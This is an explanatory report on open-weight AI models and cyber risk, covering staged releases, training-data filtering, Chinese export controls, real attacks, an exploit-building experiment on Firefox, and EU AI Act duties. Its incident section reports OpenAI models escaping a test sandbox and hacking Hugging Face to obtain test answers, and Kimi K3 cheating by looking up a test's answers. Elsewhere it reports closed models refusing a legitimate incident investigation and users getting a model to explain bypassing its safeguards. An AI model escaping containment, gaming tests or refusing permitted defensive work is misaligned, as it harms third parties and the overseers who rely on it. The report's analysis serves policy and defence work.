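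The two-week delay gave defenders little time. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan other projects' code. Security researchers commonly give a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then have to install the fix. GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind comparable closed models when it came out, so the delay lengthened the lag by roughly a tenth.

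The results of the safety tests are also unclear. The model card has pages of benchmark notes but doesn't report what the partners found or any change Z.ai made because of it. Better refusals would not have lasted long anyway, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. If the delay had a lasting benefit, it was probably that people fixed flaws in time.

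OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the scores give his concern some support. DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in the British and American government tests in July. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at developing exploits.

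### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make the model itself less capable of hacking. It found that material about cyberattacks and vulnerability research had got into two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. These were reinforcement learning and mid-training, in which a developer trains a model on more carefully chosen text after the first, longest stage. Moonshot removed the material from both stages but kept general programming material.

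Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. The company also argued that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, which gave it a reason to keep some security skills.

The restrictions lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the data therefore reduced the gain over the previous model by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

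The restrictions look more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two tries with the restricted model would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single try with the unrestricted version. This overstates the attacker's advantage, because the model probably fails some tasks on every attempt.

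Moonshot compared its model with an unrestricted version, which is the right way to isolate the effect of removing data, but the evidence is still thin. The company chose the test, and outsiders can't see whether its tasks resemble real attacks. The unrestricted version also scored close to the maximum, so the test may have been too easy to show how much the restrictions affect harder attacks, where the difference could be larger than 9.5 points.

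A more serious problem is that Moonshot's figures compare two models as the company trained them. Someone who wants to attack computers with Kimi K3.1 Pro can first fine-tune it on hacking tasks, so its score after fine-tuning matters most. OpenAI tried to measure this kind of score for gpt-oss.

Moonshot's aim of not extending the absolute frontier is also lenient. It still allows the company to publish a model as dangerous as the best closed one, and a more dangerous one whenever the closed frontier advances. In an interview with Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing such material a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

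### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Trained refusals are easy to undo because the knowledge is still in the model. If a model never learned the subject, an attacker has to train the model on it.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). The researchers filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, the filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of dangerous biology but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

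The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models, as an attacker might, on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. Methods that try to erase knowledge after training are much weaker. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid some of the best of these methods.

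Still, 300 million tokens is not a large attack in computing terms. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

which a single data-centre chip can do in less than a day. Collecting the right texts would be the harder part. The experiment shows that filtering resists an attacker with a big library and a small budget, and leaves open how it would hold up against one who could afford to train for months.

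Filtering also fails if the attacker gives the model the missing information, for example by supplying the relevant papers and asking it to explain them. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could use dangerous facts that appeared in their instructions or came from a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of the defences the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. This weakness matters more as models improve, because a stronger model can make better use of a document it has never seen.

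Hacking ability is hard to limit mainly because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A programmer fixing a flaw has to find it first, as does a criminal exploiting it. Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which training material leads to which abilities. Moonshot kept general programming in the training data, and the model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks. Biology has the same problem to a lesser degree. Research on how viruses spread can lead to vaccines, but a developer can probably remove specialised virology without making the model worse at most jobs.

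Moonshot's filtering may also be easier to reverse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material before training began, whereas Moonshot reportedly removed it from later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. If the first stage still included ordinary text about computer security, the model would have kept much of the background knowledge. GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add to an unchanged base model. A well-funded group could give Kimi K3.1 Pro the practice that Moonshot left out, although it would have to build the practice tasks and pay to train a very large model.

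The results from small models may not hold for larger ones either. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may work out some of what its developer filtered out of its training data. OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss had little visible effect on its biology scores. In newer experiments, researchers train a dangerous ability into a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. So far this has worked only at small scale.

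Even with these limits, filtering seems to be the most useful precaution an open developer can take inside the model. It is cheap, it still works after the developer loses control of the model, and it makes misuse harder for people who would otherwise download a version without refusals. It works better against biological weapons than against hacking, so it is less useful to a developer worried mainly about hackers.

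### How much scrutiny should a trailing model get?

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of scrutiny on how a new open model compares with the best closed ones. Models well below the closed frontier need only light checks. A model that matches the frontier should go through standardised evaluations and follow shared safety guidance. A model that exceeds it should undergo the most intensive tests and an outside audit before release, and continuous monitoring afterwards.

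GLM-5.3 is hard to place on this scale. By Z.ai's own figures, it was slightly better than the closed models at finding flaws and far worse at exploiting them. It needed an outside audit before release if its placement depends on its most advanced dangerous skill, but much less than that if placement depends on an average. The framework leaves this to overall judgement, which gives a developer that wants to publish quickly some room to choose the convenient answer.

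The framework also sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, which don't depend directly on the frontier. Developers can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions. They should release a yellow model in stages or restrict access to it, and suspend the release of a red one. To choose a zone, they consider where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because of the last factor, a model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once defences have improved.

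Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, though three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai and are describing their own company's decision. A staged release that ends with publishing the full weights can only postpone the risk. It is worth doing if defenders use the time, or if the developer is prepared to stop the release when a test goes badly.

*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, instead proposes tiers based on demonstrated safety. Under this proposal, a developer should publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that the developer can effectively reduce the risks. Most current models could stay open. If a model is above a safety threshold but would still be valuable to science, the developer could restrict downloads to researchers whose identity and credentials it had checked. It could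 also let researchers experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled system that doesn't give them the weights. According to the report, some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose an open model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, but closed models on sale are a year ahead of it. The Chinese framework would call for a simplified evaluation because the model trails the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* would require the developer to show that it could control the danger before publishing anything, regardless of that gap. The model could still fall in the Chinese framework's red zone if the simplified evaluation revealed the danger.

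*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The Chinese framework instead leaves most decisions to developers, which makes it easier to adopt but also easier for them to apply loosely.

The proposal in *Beyond the Binary* also has practical problems. *Beyond the Binary* compares restricted downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which only approved researchers can use. Meta tried a similar arrangement with LLaMA in 2023, and someone leaked the weights within days. A sandbox avoids this because the weights never leave the developer's control, but researchers then lose much of the independence that makes open models attractive. Since no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, a developer could rarely prove that a model with dangerous abilities was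 safe to publish, so in practice the decision would depend on where the institutes set the threshold.

Distance from the closed frontier is a sensible way to decide which models to test first, because testers have limited time and small developers can't afford elaborate evaluations. But the frontier keeps moving, which makes distance from it a poor way to decide whether to publish.

### What Beijing asks of open releases

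China has regulated generative AI services since 2023 through its Interim Measures. *Beyond the Binary* observes that the measures apply to open and closed models alike, but focus mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for dangerous abilities.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, addresses open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its third version in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell people about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and a list of prohibited uses is hard to enforce. Meta's licence ruled out military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

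In the summer of 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met developers including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that Beijing already had the power to limit open releases, and suggested that it had not done so because officials were not worried enough about security.

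On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model if it meets any of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model is known to have reached this level, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
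- It has at least 2 trillion weights. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models qualified when the draft came out.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. The draft doesn't name a ranking body.

GLM-5.3 is well below the limits on computing and size, but the top-ten condition could cover a model like it. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the ministry also gave safety reasons, including the risk that someone could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. How far these rules would apply to a general model with both skills will depend on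 the final wording.

The controls would exempt technology that is already public, so they would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through online services, and that the ministry plans to clear open-source releases almost as soon as companies file the paperwork. If the ministry does so, the rule would work more like a register of open releases than a limit on them.

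Companies have had to register covered exports since the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained clearance to publish weights and authorise use abroad, according to a state-linked account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. Neither account mentions a safety test as a condition.

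The draft may have made developers more cautious, but it is hard to tell. In November, Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson say these decisions came after the proposed ban, but Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Moonshot must have removed the training data before the draft appeared, because it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro only about a week later. The summer meetings or the public argument over GLM-5.3 could have influenced Moonshot.

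The public consultation was due to close on 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), and the rules were still a draft when Ding and Anderson wrote later that month. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the models flow for now while making clear that it could stop them. An automatically granted licence would make that simple, since officials could start refusing it without a new law.

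## Attack and defence with open models in 2026

Both attackers and defenders used open-weight models in 2026. Most of the reported attacks are familiar ones that AI makes faster and cheaper, and the reports rarely identify the model used. In an October experiment, GLM-5.3, which is about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had the fixes. Which side benefits more from wide access to such models probably depends on how quickly defences reach the people who need them.

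### Faster and cheaper, but not new

In July, Semafor judged that Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage. By November, the British government was describing real attacks that used open models.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that give a language model the tools and instructions to carry out much of an attack by itself. Security testers originally wrote them to probe systems with the owner's permission. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency's officials as saying that attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers offer unauthorised access to a developer's service, so an attacker can use a closed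 model without opening an account with the developer.

Some victims suffered outages and others lost control of their systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the framework that currently gets the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The security firm Infrawatch found frameworks of this kind on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. That figure is not a count of attacks or open models, and some machines may belong to legitimate testers.

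The weaknesses were old, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. NCSC said that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Compared with a human attacker, a framework works faster, searches more thoroughly and costs little. It also makes a lot of noise, which helps defenders notice it, although NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter.

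A model can add a lot of risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it gives attackers no new abilities. For example, a hypothetical criminal who extorts $20,000 from one in every 200 small companies they attack makes $100 per attempt on average. These attacks would lose money if each attempt took $500 of a skilled person's time, but if a model could make each attempt for $5, they would be profitable and many more companies would become targets.

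### How much of this is due to open models?

NCSC does not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access, so its account can't show how many attacks depended on open weights. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have switched to a reseller.

Other reports of the rise are even less specific. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes a US company that contacted its hackers to give in to their demands. The hackers replied that they would return when they had capacity. The story suggests that AI now makes many attacks possible, but it does not identify the models the hackers ran.

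More direct evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said even freely available models such as DeepSeek's can become powerful hacking tools with good software around them. Many groups did well enough without the best open or closed models. They used older ones whose safeguards were easy to overcome, sometimes just by starting a new session and trying again.

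Loui also described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target, asked an AI agent for a way in and gave it almost no further guidance. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Johnson's account doesn't name the model, so the case is evidence about AI agents in general.

Russian hackers have retrained open models for their own intelligence needs instead of building models from scratch, according to the NCSC's annual review, as reported in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. This is probably the clearest case in which openness itself helped an attacker, because someone with resold access to a closed model can't retrain it in private. ITPro doesn't report what the hackers achieved with the retrained models.

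Talk on criminal forums is weaker evidence. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own restrictions. These discussions show interest in using the model, but not that any attack succeeded.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

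Epoch AI tested a more demanding kind of attack, which exploits the "patch gap" between a security fix appearing in public code and the update reaching users. Firefox has this gap because Mozilla develops it in public. Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them, but it used to take scarce expertise to recognise one, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version.

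*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could do this by itself. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers gave the model simple tools and access to public information for each version of Firefox, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The model then tried, without further help, to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

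The open model GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian-language article on the experiment. Firefox has about 200 million users.

According to the same article, every attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again each time, so the public fixes supplied only part of what it needed. Finding that flaw was arguably more impressive than interpreting the fixes, but the six successes were not independent because they all relied on it. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, which was closed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

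The researchers also tried Chrome and failed after spending about $100,000. That is some reassurance for Chrome's users, but a stronger model might succeed. Users who update late are in more danger. Kumari reports that Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash combine two known Chrome flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

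Epoch AI's experiment shows why a model's distance from the frontier can be a poor guide to its danger. GLM-5.3 had to finish before Mozilla's next release, and the existence of a better closed model did not protect users waiting for that update. The six versions covered 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week on average. A model that needs at most two days can often finish well before the next release if the fix becomes public early enough.

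The patch gap also limits how much preparation time helps. Once an open model has this skill, every new fix starts a race between attackers building an exploit and defenders installing the update. The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they use it to speed up their updates before that point. Software makers had a warning from an earlier, similar test by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and 8 from 21 Windows kernel fixes. In the autumn, the patch gap was still long enough for GLM-5.3 to build exploits.

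Epoch AI recommends that software makers deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair. But a rushed update can break the system it is meant to protect. Johnson links some of November's technology outages to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

This experiment isn't evidence that criminals have attacked Firefox this way, and they would also have to get people to visit the page. But $1,000 is a small obstacle, and anyone can download the model.

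### An open model on the defending side

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, investigators gave records of the attack to leading closed models. The providers blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

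Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models had carried out the attack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters for an internal hacking test. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

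Kimi K3, an open model, cheated in a similar but milder way. Business Standard reports that it looked up the answers to a security test using an internet connection its testers had left open by mistake. It did not break into anyone else's system. The more serious of the two incidents involved closed models, and the affected company investigated it with an open model that trailed the frontier.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using them to investigate the attack when the two companies got in touch. A trailing model was good enough because reading the records of an attack takes less skill than carrying one out.

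Openness helped because no outside company could block the work, and the stolen credentials in the records never left Hugging Face's machines. Closed developers could avoid blocking trusted defenders by approving them in advance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for this, but a company that applies in the middle of an attack may lose time. Even with approval, a defender that has to send its records to someone else would still be sharing any stolen credentials in them. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

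The case also shows why attacks made with open models are hard to count. Even with detailed records, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used an open model or jailbroken a closed one. It found out because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal would not have done.

### Who gains more from wide access?

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the incident that every defender needs broad access to AI. He believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

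SaferAI's tests give both men some support. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals makes it useful to criminals, and also made it useful to Hugging Face.

Delangue's argument works best for software whose makers can fix the flaws a model finds. Mythos Preview found 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this is good news in the long run, because attackers have traditionally had the advantage of spending months looking for a single flaw that defenders had missed. That advantage shrinks if finding flaws becomes easy for everyone. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees, provided defenders can get fixes to users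 quickly, and Epoch AI's experiment shows how much that speed matters.

Firefox also had more flaws left to find than Mozilla's title suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes another 81 serious flaws, found after several generations of models had already examined the browser. Each fix makes Firefox safer once it reaches users, but until then it may give attackers a clue to the flaw.

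Both sets of discoveries came from closed models with restricted access, so they don't show that defenders need open weights. A large organisation such as Mozilla can get approval to use a restricted model, but a volunteer project may find it easier to download an open one.

NCSC's technology chief for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is probably that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital whose agent crashes its own may have to turn patients away.

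Anthropic's Dario Amodei says people should test whether openness helps defenders more than attackers instead of assuming it does. For hacking, Papadatos seems closer to right for now, since the victims NCSC describes were hacked through weaknesses they could have fixed long ago. A better model would have helped them only if someone had acted on its advice. Delangue may prove right about well-maintained software in the longer term.

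### Why biology may be different

Giving attackers and defenders the same model helps defenders much less with biological weapons than with software. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often suggest the repair too, as GPT-6 Cyber did for Firefox, but a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus does not also produce a vaccine. A vaccine can take years, while a software fix may take days.

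Closed models also seem to restrict biology questions more strictly than open ones. Semafor notes that Claude Fable sends even simple biology questions to a weaker model. That makes GLM-5.2's lack of refusals more worrying, although its answers are not necessarily correct or useful.

Two things narrow the difference. Biological attackers need materials and laboratory skill as well as advice, which slows them down and gives suppliers a chance to stop them. A lot of software also takes far longer to repair than a browser. A hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't update without interrupting care, so an available fix may not protect it for years.

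Even so, a rule that allows open releases after a short delay makes more sense for hacking than for biology. Software makers can use a few months to find flaws and speed up their updates, and hospitals can at least disconnect what they can't repair.

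## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts most open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not the weights are public. A model normally falls into this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a fixed threshold that models behind the frontier also reach. How far a model trails the frontier matters mainly if its developer contests the classification. Several of the duties were also written for models that their developers still control. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026.

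### Which duties an open-source model escapes

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

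The European Commission's text of *Article 53* contains the basic duties and the open-source exception. The table adds the duties from neighbouring articles.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
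| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. The weights reveal little about the training data, so the developer must still meet the two duties that concern data.

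This reasoning doesn't apply to systemic risk, because publishing a model lets outsiders study it but doesn't make it any less useful for a cyberattack.

Below the systemic-risk class, the Act's exemption for open models spares developers more paperwork than safety work. Developers of small closed models must document their test results, but they don't have to look for systemic risks either.

### What counts as open source

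To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code. De Gregorio (2025) warned in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the Act left "open source" undefined. If the definition required developers to release training data, most open-weight models would lose the exemption, but if it required only weights, risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission's guidelines, published two months after the paper, don't require training data but set strict conditions for licences.

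A model does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses. A user limit like the one in Meta's Llama 2 licence would disqualify a model. Moonshot's requirement that high-revenue companies sign a separate agreement before reselling access to Kimi K3 would most likely disqualify that model too.

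Developers can sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model without losing the exemption. They can also verify users' identities for security, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.

### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's current text, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure directly, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

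Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their weights on every token. Many large open models send each token through only some of their weights, and for these P should be the number of active weights, because the others do no calculation. Kimi K3 reportedly uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time. It therefore crosses the line when

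D = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Using all 2.8 trillion weights by mistake would overstate the compute 27 times.

Training on sixteen trillion tokens is not unusual. One of the Commission's examples is a model with only 600 million weights that was trained on 36 trillion. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on that much data would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the limit. The largest Chinese model known when Beijing proposed its export controls had used about 2 × 10²⁵.

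The formula covers only ordinary training. Developers must add the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including any data they discarded. They don't have to count failed experiments, or the training of a teacher model whose answers they use for distillation. The last exclusion favours developers behind the frontier, who can acquire some of a stronger model's ability without counting most of the computing that produced it.

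The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that was slightly over the threshold.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

A model can reach the AI Act's compute threshold without getting any closer to the frontier. If the leading developer uses four times as much compute each year, and a follower always uses a tenth as much as the leader, the follower will eventually reach the threshold while still using a tenth of the leader's compute.

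| Year | Leader's operations | Follower's operations | Is the follower over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 1 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

In year 2, the law presumes that the follower's model is among the most advanced, although the leader still uses ten times as much compute.

A fixed compute threshold covers both the leader's year-0 model and the follower's year-2 model. That is an advantage if danger depends on a model's absolute ability, because the follower's model is probably the more capable of the two. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold also misses some dangerous models trained with less compute.

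Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. That could justify raising it, to limit the class to models near the frontier, or lowering it, to include models that reach the same abilities with less compute. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10²⁵. China's draft export controls and California's law on frontier models both use a figure ten times higher.

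The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test, which would deal with efficient models more directly.

### Arguing that a model is behind

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training compute threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can also argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. The developer's duties apply while the Commission decides. Good safeguards are not a reason to remove a model from the class.

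Trailing the frontier helps most directly here. A model barely over the threshold that scores like closed models from two years earlier would have a good case. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind in early December, would probably have a poor one. The Commission hasn't specified how many months or points behind a model would need to be.

The Act treats systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the level of ability that puts a model in this group to change over time. If a model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus is in the group today, a new open model with the same ability might fall outside it in two years because closed models have improved, even if nobody has developed a vaccine.

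The Commission can probably avoid this result. It says the level will depend on how risks evolve as well as on capabilities, and it can designate a model because of its impact even if training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But it would have to use that discretion, because the definition would no longer cover the model if read as purely relative.

### The Code of Practice's lighter path

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Developers who don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

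The Code's safety chapter sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers compare the two models separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison.

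The new model must then score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known difference in design, safeguards or conditions of use that would increase the risk. If it passes, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

The developer of a model behind the frontier often can't use a stronger closed model as the reference. Moonshot, for example, can't inspect Claude's safeguards. OpenAI could inspect those of its own o3, but anyone can remove the refusals from gpt-oss, so a lower benchmark score alone wouldn't show that gpt-oss was as safe as o3.

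An older open-weight model is easier to use as a reference, because anyone can examine it and strip its safeguards in the same way. The lighter path therefore suits a developer whose new model trails the best open models, but does little for one about to publish the most capable open model so far. This is reasonable, because that release is the most likely to give attackers something new.

The requirement for a full assessment also limits gradual, unnoticed increases in risk, because a developer can't use each lightly checked model as the reference for the next, slightly stronger one. However, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless there is reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

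The Code also exempts developers from its security standard for protecting a model's weights if people can already download a more capable model.

### Duties that assume control

Developers of systemic-risk models still have duties after release. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires them to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The Commission expects them to do this throughout the model's life.

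De Gregorio points out that open developers can't do much of this, because they lose control of the model on release. Users can disable watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Protecting the weights from theft also has no purpose once they are public.

The drafters of the Code recognised part of the problem. According to *Beyond the Binary*, they accepted in the final version that misuse of open models is hard to monitor, and encouraged developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. That is sensible, but it makes the assessment before release far more important.

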